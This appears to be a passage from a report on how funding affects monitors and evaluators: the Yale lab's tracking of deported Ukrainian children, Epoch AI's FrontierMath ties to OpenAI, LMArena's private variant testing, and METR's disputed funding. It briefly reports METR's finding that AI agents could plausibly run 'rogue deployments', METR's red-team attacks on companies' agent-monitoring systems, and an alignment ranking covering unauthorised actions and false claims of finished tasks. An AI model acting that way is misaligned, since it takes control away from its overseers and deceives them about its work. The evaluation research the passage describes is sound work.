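The Yale lab's connection to government was much closer. In May 2022 the State Department set up the Conflict Observatory, a programme to document Russian war crimes in Ukraine from satellite images and public sources, with an initial $6 million. The lab was one of several partners. The funder's influence on the choice of target was explicit, because the programme existed to investigate one side of a war.

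One of the lab's subjects was Russia's transfer of Ukrainian children to camps and Russian families. Ukraine has identified more than 19,000 deported or forcibly transferred children. Russia says it evacuated them from danger. The researchers compared satellite images of suspected camps with posts and photographs from Russian officials, local news reports and the camps. In February 2023 they reported that at least 6,000 children had passed through a network of 43 facilities. The following month the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and his children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the deportation of children. The court has not published the evidence behind the warrants, so outsiders can't tell how much the lab contributed.

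In December 2024 the lab traced 314 children into Russia's adoption and fostering system, partly through official databases that advertised them to prospective parents. It left the children's identities out of the public report to protect them. Outsiders can therefore check this evidence less easily than evidence about a missile launcher, and sceptics have more reason to ask who paid for the work. They would still have to explain the children's profiles on Russian government websites.

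The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and ended the lab's funding soon afterwards, while it was seeking a settlement with Russia. In March members of Congress wrote that they had reason to believe the programme's data had been deleted. The State Department denied this, and MITRE, the nonprofit contractor that had managed the programme, said a former partner still held the data. But the researchers had lost access to the repository. After an outcry the department restored funding for a few weeks so that the lab could hand over its material to Europol, the EU's police agency.

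The lab expected to close that summer. Private donations kept it open, and in September 2025 it listed at least 210 places where Russia had taken Ukrainian children, almost five times as many as it had counted in 2023. The lab's findings did not visibly change after donors replaced the government, which is some evidence that the State Department had not been dictating them. The lab's future is less secure, though, because public sympathy for a threatened project may not last as long as a government contract.

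### Discredited or closed

Bellingcat and the Yale lab faced different dangers. The NED's grants were small enough that Bellingcat could have carried on without them, but they damaged its reputation, and the damage has outlasted the money. Bellingcat's stricter policy can prevent similar grants, but critics can still cite the old ones years after the last workshop.

Russia made the same accusation about the Yale lab's findings, but governments and courts still took an interest in them. A change of policy in Washington nearly closed the lab, without anyone having to object to a particular report. At about the same time, in early 2025, the NED lost access to its funds and suspended support for nearly 2,000 partners, although the freeze on foreign aid did not legally apply to it. Bellingcat had already given up its grant and was unaffected.

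A foundation can do this too, but MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees nearly three years to prepare, while the Yale lab had weeks. A government's leadership also changes on a fixed schedule, and the new leaders may regard a monitor's work as their predecessors' foreign policy. Having more funders would have protected the lab's payroll, but protecting the evidence would also have required a complete copy outside the programme's control. Because the files cover thousands of children, that copy would need secure storage and another funder to pay for it.

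## Epoch AI and LMArena: benchmark makers with money from AI companies and investors

Makers of AI tests often can't show outsiders their evidence, because a test stops measuring ability once a model has learned the answers. Readers have to trust the test's owner, so who paid for the test matters more than it does with Bellingcat's work, where critics can check the billboard in the Luhansk video for themselves.

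A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and people use it to compare AI models. Its owner can favour one developer without falsifying a score, by sharing the questions in advance, allowing extra attempts and publishing only the best one, or supplying data that resembles the test. A developer that has the questions can benefit even without training a model on them. It can test every trial version on the questions and keep the changes that raise the score, until the model does better on the benchmark than on similar problems elsewhere.

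### OpenAI's commission

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, launched the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and the best models of the time solved no more than 2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI. Epoch's later *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned hold-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI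 publicly as the sponsor.

Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

Those details came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Most had assumed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch's fuller statement weakens that excuse, because the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla admits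 that it told only contributors who explicitly asked.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Outsiders could not check either statement. The title of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus on how OpenAI had presented o3. Marcus had good reason to complain about secrecy, but nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test of the model.

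### How a hold-out set works

A hold-out set is a set of test problems that a benchmark's owner withholds from a developer. The owner runs the developer's model on both these problems and the ones the developer has seen. If the two sets are equally hard and the model does much better on the one the developer has seen, the developer has probably tuned the model to the test, deliberately or not.

Besiroglu's apology mentioned an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set," but Epoch was still finalising it. According to Epoch's fuller statement, the set would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would own them and receive their wording but not their solutions. This gives less protection than the apology implied, because a company with the wording could pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

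Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of all such problems, and Epoch tests it on 250 that OpenAI has seen in full and 50 that OpenAI has not. Chance alone will often separate the two scores by several percentage points. The gap would have to be about 13 points before Epoch could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Epoch could therefore detect that a model had memorised the answers, but would probably miss a five-point gain from repeated practice.

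When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, less than half of OpenAI's figure. The gap could have innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better tools. It had also used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had shown the previous December. The gap is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but better evidence that customers should not expect a released product to match the score a company announced months before.

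### Epoch's new rules and its income

Sevilla conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and tell contributors and the public from the start who was funding them. These promises did not cover Tier 4, an extra set of much harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned and that no other AI company could see.

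One of Epoch's newer benchmarks has no answers to leak because it consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model must prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, so the benchmark is probably too hard to distinguish between weaker models.

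Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the money from donations with a stated amount. That total includes $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient has no AI model to sell, but Epoch would be in serious trouble if Coefficient stopped funding it, as several nuclear research groups were when MacArthur stopped funding them.

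Epoch works for AI companies, although some other evaluators, such as METR, refuse payment from them. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as government bodies and investment firms. Epoch doesn't disclose the amounts it receives for this work and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so readers can't calculate how much of its income comes from the companies whose models it tests. Epoch says it insists on full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

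Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry's success. Epoch discloses the holdings but not the amounts.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI posted a warning on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's public page. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were right. A month later it released a second version. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

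Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, as one would expect if every model had been losing points for correct answers to faulty problems. The errors had therefore misled people who used FrontierMath to judge how good the models were at mathematics more than those who used it to rank them.

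Epoch handled the problem well once it knew about it. It published the warning before it had a fix, counted the corrections and removals, and kept the old version available for comparison. But by then, companies had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half.

Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the mistakes. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, so most mathematicians could not check the rest, whereas anyone with a satellite image could check Karber's claims about Chinese missile bases. OpenAI was one of the few outsiders able to look for mistakes, because it had most of the problems and solutions. It seems to have helped check them, since Epoch's list of collaborations includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" with OpenAI in 2026.

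### A ranking by public vote

LMArena has no answer key. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is:

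1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

The public casts the votes, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes LMArena as a private evaluator, meaning one that hides at least part of its process. The hidden part mattered in April 2025, when it emerged that Meta had entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model customised to please human voters, which differed from the version it released to the public. In a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and promised to tighten its policies.

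Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went well beyond Meta's labelling. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that LMArena was testing privately, they also collected 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their developers.

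Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the three months, and academic labs had none. A developer could test many variants, release the one with the best score and never publish the others.

### How much private testing helps

Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of 27 ratings tends to overstate the quality of the model that earned it. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

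LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the gain depends on the spread of the variants' ratings, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The objection is correct, because the best of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the assumed spread doubles the gain. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users voted.

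That estimate also has a weakness. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal of the researchers' simulation, it came from another simulation, in which all the submissions were identical. The top scorer among 50 identical models leads only by luck, so its lead will disappear as new votes come in. Meta's variants presumably differed from one another, and if voters preferred one of them, its lead would remain however many new votes were added.

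LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if its voters want the same things as everyone else. But a developer that uses their votes to pick from 27 variants is choosing the one most likely to rank high. A rival that enters only once may rank lower even if its models are better on average.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It was right, but if noise can put four models between identical copies, small differences in rank mean little. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

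### Who gets the data

Developers can also learn from what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google's 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with publicly downloadable weights and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena countered that open models had received 40.9% of the votes, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open, and it doesn't affect the estimate that two companies had received about two-fifths of the data. The study's two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

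To see whether LMArena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained one model several times with different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard was 23.5% with no LMArena data in the training mix and 49.9% when the mix was 70% LMArena data. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on this kind of question.

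Several of the critics had an interest in the result because they work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than its competitors' models. They disclosed this, and their co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, and that its policy on such tests had been public since March 2024. It still agreed to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear.

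### What LMArena changed

By September 2025, LMArena had a new written policy that lets any developer test several unreleased variants, within the system's limits. If the developer then releases one, LMArena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new users have voted. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had largely stopped appearing in contests without notice, while LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired.

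Preliminary ratings deal with luck but not with selection. LMArena still shares the results of private tests only with the developer and removes the unreleased model from the site. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Willison complained that LMArena's first response had skipped this point, and said the unpublished scores would have helped the public judge how well each company was building useful models.

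### Investors and customers

Before LMArena was a company, it relied on gifts and grants from Google's data-science platform Kaggle, the AI company Together AI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, a Turkish report based on one by Bloomberg. It became a company in the spring of 2025 and changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

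| Date | Raised from investors | Reported valuation | Latest annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | no commercial product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million |

The figures for the first round come from Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*, and those for the later ones from UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the latest round, and Andreessen Horowitz took part again. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led an investment round for Anthropic in 2025, so some of Arena's owners also own shares in companies it ranks. Moody's favoured companies that its large shareholders had invested in, but nobody has published a study of whether Arena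 does the same.

LMArena's revenue creates a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2025, four months after a dispute over private testing by large developers, it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed private analysis of how models perform with its users. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to refine their models. Rating agencies made a similar change when they began to charge bond issuers.

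Arena has less room to favour a customer than a rating agency did, because users cast the votes and don't know which model they are judging. But Arena still decides how often each model appears, how many variants a developer can test and what data the developer receives. *The Leaderboard Illusion* questioned these decisions, and customers now have a commercial reason to care about them.

Arena's latest ranking covers alignment, which here includes whether a model takes unauthorised actions or falsely claims to have finished a task. OpenAI's models led the preliminary results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. A low rank for alignment could embarrass a paying customer far more than a low rank for style, so Arena has more to be careful about.

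### What disclosure repaired

Disclosure helped Epoch's readers more than its contributors. Readers who know that OpenAI had the problems can discount OpenAI's scores, rely more on the hold-out set or compare only the other companies' models. Mathematicians who would have refused to work for OpenAI cannot take their problems back. Epoch also could not establish afterward how OpenAI had used the problems before December 2024, because the evidence is inside OpenAI.

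LMArena's written policy helped smaller developers by telling them that they can test several variants too, but it doesn't help them build as many as 27. It helped readers less, because they still see only the winning variant and don't know how many others it beat in private.

Arena could fix that by publishing the number of variants behind each rating, along with their scores. It could also publish how much each ranked developer pays it. Outsiders could then check, as economists did with bond ratings, whether a developer's models appear more often or rank higher after it becomes a customer. Epoch already publishes the amounts it receives from nearly all its large donors, and could easily do the same for AI companies. Some clients might object, but Epoch has already been hurt by letting OpenAI decide what it could tell the public.

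## METR: an AI evaluator funded by donors and accused of a conflict of interest

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies. But in September 2026 critics accused it of being paid by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their main evidence was that a philanthropist's foundation, which supports many groups in METR's field, held Anthropic shares.

The dispute began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's. He gave METR as an example. Two days later Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, published on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*,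 which did not check the claims.

The next day, the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) traced METR's roots to leading figures in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good per unit of money or time. The article also mocked the group's supposed views on borders and pronouns, which have no bearing on whether its measurements are right. It described METR as a team that could "regulate AI," although METR cannot force a company to do anything.

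### METR's work and income

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

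METR also helped invent some of the policies it now reviews. In 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and many companies adopted similar policies. METR's reputation therefore depends partly on how well those policies work, whoever funds it.

METR gets nearly all its income from donations. The donors it lists include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds that combine many people's gifts, such as one run by Longview Philanthropy. It also lists the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together and gave METR its first institutional-scale funding. Government funders include Britain's AI Security Institute, which is a donor, and the European AI Office, which provides a small part of METR's income through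 an advisory contract.

According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Protos doubled this to get $142 million a year, which is a mistake because donors may spread a commitment over several years or not repeat it. Unlike Epoch, METR does not publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders can only guess how much it depends on any one of them.

METR's rule against industry money has become stricter. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision makers and supplied less than half its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. But it still accepts free access to models, including a large volume of tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use.

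### From Anthropic's shares to METR's budget

Bass argues that METR depends too much on Anthropic's success to risk harming the company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, which funds much of METR's field. Bass writes that many of METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did, and that they will have more to give if it thrives.

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and has said that all the family's shares are in the foundation, with "no personal benefit." The shares' value is less certain. Bass puts it at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Forbes had estimated the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Bass's figure therefore matches the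 top of Forbes's estimate, and the foundation's percentage may have fallen as Anthropic issued new shares.

Bass also claims that these shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Protos reports that the foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. If the $7.7 billion of shares were added to those assets, they would make up about 43% of the total. The true share could be higher if the other assets have shrunk, or lower if the stake in Anthropic is below the ceiling, but either way Good Ventures has a large amount of money in one company.

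The evidence linking the foundation to METR is much thinner. Good Ventures gives mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main funder. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, responded to the charge by saying that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. He was right, but this matters little because Good Ventures can use the gains to pay for grants that Coefficient recommends.

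More importantly, METR names neither organisation as a donor, although its list ends with "many others," so either could still have given. The clearest funding on record went to METR's parent body, ARC. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave ARC less than $2 million in general support in 2022. ARC also did theoretical research, so its evaluation team would have received only part of that. Even the whole amount would be less than 3% of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

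Good Ventures' money could also reach METR through pooled funds, but outsiders cannot tell how much does without figures from METR or the funds. Bass's claim holds only if the amount is large, since a small amount would not leave METR dependent on Anthropic's fortunes. Pew and Packard, whose wealth came originally from oil and Hewlett-Packard respectively, would survive Anthropic's failure.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a more direct link between Anthropic and METR's funding. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its sources of support. A large early investor in Anthropic therefore does help pay for METR, although METR does not say how much came this way. The claim that Tallinn's stake affects METR's findings is an inference, and no one has produced an example of it happening.

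The fund's procedure makes detailed control by a donor seem unlikely. It asks outside recommenders to assess applicants. The blogger thezvi (2025), who has done this three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there was no time to investigate every promising application seriously, so recommenders had to rely on rules of thumb. A hurried recommender who knows the field may favour applicants with familiar views, the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modelled.

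METR's donor list has other links to Anthropic's investors. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, invested in the same 2021 round as Tallinn and Moskovitz. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, and METR thanks individual Jane Street employees. These links are better documented than the supposed payment from Good Ventures, though again the sums are not public, and a donor's shareholding does not show why the donor gave.

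These donors were interested in AI risk before they held the shares. Open Philanthropy was funding work on the subject by 2015, about six years before Anthropic existed. More likely, the same worry led some rich people both to pay for safety research and to invest in a company that promised to be careful. That weakens Bass's description of a machine built by Anthropic, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Moody's favouritism towards its large shareholders' investments is at most a loose parallel, because Good Ventures does not own METR.

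The money may become harder to trace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late November 2026, and thezvi had already predicted that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would soon have large sums to give away. METR's rule blocks gifts that employees direct to METR, but as stated it does not clearly cover former employees, or pooled funds that accept employees' money and let fund managers choose the recipients. Bellingcat had to tighten its policy on government money after critics found a similar gap.

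### Housemates, spouses and colleagues

The personal ties are easier to document than the payments. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety strategy. He had been Dario Amodei's roommate, according to AFP's *Effective Altruism*. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, lived in the same group house as the two men, and he and Dario Amodei both advised Open Philanthropy at the time.

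The founder of METR's parent body, a leader of its field's largest funder and the head of a company it assesses were once housemates. None of them runs METR, so the ties do not show that anyone can give it orders. More recently, Ajeya Cotra, who used to manage grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, joined METR's staff.

METR discloses its own ties to AI companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts some AI company staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that some people who worked directly on one of METR's assessments had close personal relationships with company staff. These relationships are more worrying than Moskovitz's shares, because an evaluator will probably think more about a friend who has to answer for a bad report than about a foundation's portfolio.

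The usual defence is that the field is too small for evaluators to avoid ties to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. That explains why evaluators know people in the industry, but not why an evaluator has to share a building with them, since METR has $71 million in new commitments and could presumably rent its own office.

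### The structural objection

Two critics make arguments that do not depend on Bass's figures. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

Gyges judges METR's independence by the standards for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to meet that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges praises METR for admitting its social ties and uses those admissions as evidence.

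METR may be able to fix its staff shortage, since donors can pay for more people. It lists 25 technical staff, which is few for monitoring several companies that employ thousands. Recruitment will remain difficult, because AI companies would pay very well to hire the people METR wants.

More donations cannot give METR the authority it lacks. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas banks cannot dismiss the resident government supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators. Anthropic can also end METR's ordinary access to its unreleased models. If companies stopped giving METR free tokens for public models, it could buy them, but only Anthropic can provide access to a model it has not released. METR acknowledges that free computing and work with nonpublic models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." This in-kind support gives Anthropic more direct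 leverage over METR than the shares give Good Ventures.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks beyond METR to the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that has called for embedded evaluators who are "meaningfully independent." He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that create evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators. His example is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and Longview before co-founding Guidelight, another member of the forum.

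He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid a group called "Cleaner Futures" to watch them. Most people would doubt that group's independence even without proof that it had changed a finding. He expects defenders to reply that the shares now belong to charitable foundations, and answers that the structure still gives the public a reason for distrust.

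The analogy fits a donor such as Tallinn fairly well, but few people who fear the oil industry have made a fortune, as some AI donors have, by investing in a company they hoped would be safer. In AI, donors' fears and investments may push an evaluator in different directions. Bak-Coleman's diagram also shows a former job, a board seat and a large grant as the same kind of link, and he admits that it is incomplete and that he relied heavily on AI to build it. It supports his argument that the field is close-knit better than it supports any conclusion about how much influence one donor has.

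Bass asks whether METR's funding makes it dishonest, while Bak-Coleman asks whether outsiders have reason to accept it as a judge. Outsiders could lack such a reason even if METR were entirely honest. Good Ventures could satisfy Bass by selling its Anthropic shares, but that would do little about the shared offices, the movement of staff or Anthropic's control of access.

### The "reasonable person" test

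METR's main defence is that AI companies do not pay for its conclusions. METR explains in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, and says in its conflict policy that it tries to have broad and independent funders. It is therefore not "on Anthropic's payroll" in the ordinary sense of the words. This defence does not cover staff who have friends at Anthropic, so the policy includes a separate test for them.

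Before an assessment, METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the staff working on it, and how each of them contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust" in the result. Most readers would discount an evaluator's praise for a safeguard that the evaluator's partner designed, so METR should give that job to somebody else. They would not care if the partner worked in Anthropic's canteen. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It also weighs them against the skills a project needs.

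The test is sensible because it concerns trust and doesn't require proof of bias. Its weakness is that METR has to imagine what a reasonable person would think. METR's staff are used to the relationships in question and may find them more normal than outsiders would. Before assigning the work, METR could show an anonymous list of conflicts to a few dozen people with no ties to the field and ask their opinion.

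Bak-Coleman applies the test to METR and suggests that the whole network would fail it. But the passage he quotes covers only the staff working on a particular assessment, not METR's donors, its office or its need for continued access, which affect every assessment. He has a good case that METR should apply the test to those as well, but the current policy does not require this.

### Two opposite predictions

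Critics of METR predict that it will exaggerate the danger of AI if it serves donors who fear catastrophe, or judge Anthropic leniently if it protects the company. These biases could conflict, because an inflated estimate of what Claude could do without permission would please those donors but might alarm Anthropic's customers.

Bass gets around this by arguing that fear is good for Anthropic because it creates hype and a demand for regulation that Anthropic could shape. His theory then fits both an alarming report and a reassuring one, so neither is much evidence for or against it. A more useful version would predict that METR overrates AI's abilities in general but judges Anthropic more favorably than its rivals.

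The record shows little sign of favorable treatment. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They reported new vulnerabilities at both companies. These are only two exercises, though, and a count of flaws would not show whether METR described each company's flaws equally harshly.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani for the Associated Press. The finding was awkward for Amodei, who had just asked the industry to slow down. But investors considering Anthropic's shares that month may have liked it, and it gave people worried about AI another reason to worry. The finding is about equally consistent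 with exaggeration, favouritism and honest measurement by METR.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR's best-known result of 2025 is harder to explain as exaggeration. METR wanted to measure how much AI tools sped up skilled programmers, since faster programming could also speed up AI development. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which typically took an hour or two.

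METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result. When they could use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading models.

| Effect of AI on the time a task took | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
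| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

METR (2025) described the slowdown as surprising and called it a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 2% to 39% more time. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to add. But the trial had a clear design, and its result went against both predictions about METR. It made AI look less powerful than most people had assumed, and the AI tested was mainly Anthropic's.

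Further work that METR published that August supported the same conclusion. METR gave 18 tasks from similar projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to merge without changes. Automatic scoring, which METR uses for its own headline measurements, had therefore made the model look more useful than it was.

The result did not last in a later version of the trial, which METR reported on in February 2026. The original developers who returned seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the confidence interval still included no effect. METR warned that its estimate of the speedup was unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. The tools had improved a great deal in a year, which is a simpler explanation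 for the change than a retreat to the view METR's donors preferred, and METR was open about the flaw in its data.

### The correction to the time horizons

METR is better known for its time horizons, which estimate how long a task an AI model can complete. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the estimated chance of success is:

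1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when t equals h, so a two-hour horizon means the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean the model can work unattended for two hours.

In March 2026 METR corrected a problem in its statistical modelling, and the correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Such problems affect the estimates for recent models most because these models solve nearly all the short tasks, so their estimated horizons depend on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

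The correction is weak evidence against the charge of exaggeration, since METR itself announced that its most alarming numbers were too high. The error had made AI look more capable, as a critic would have predicted, but an honest mistake could have done the same, and one mistake doesn't show a pattern. The correction was also small compared with METR's original margin of error for Opus 4.6, which ran from roughly 6 to 98 hours, and the rapid upward trend remained.

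The correction is even weaker evidence about leniency. A shorter time horizon makes Claude look safer, which might please Anthropic, but also less capable, which might not. Unless critics specify in advance which effect Anthropic would care about, they can interpret the correction as either helping or hurting Anthropic.

### What this record can't establish

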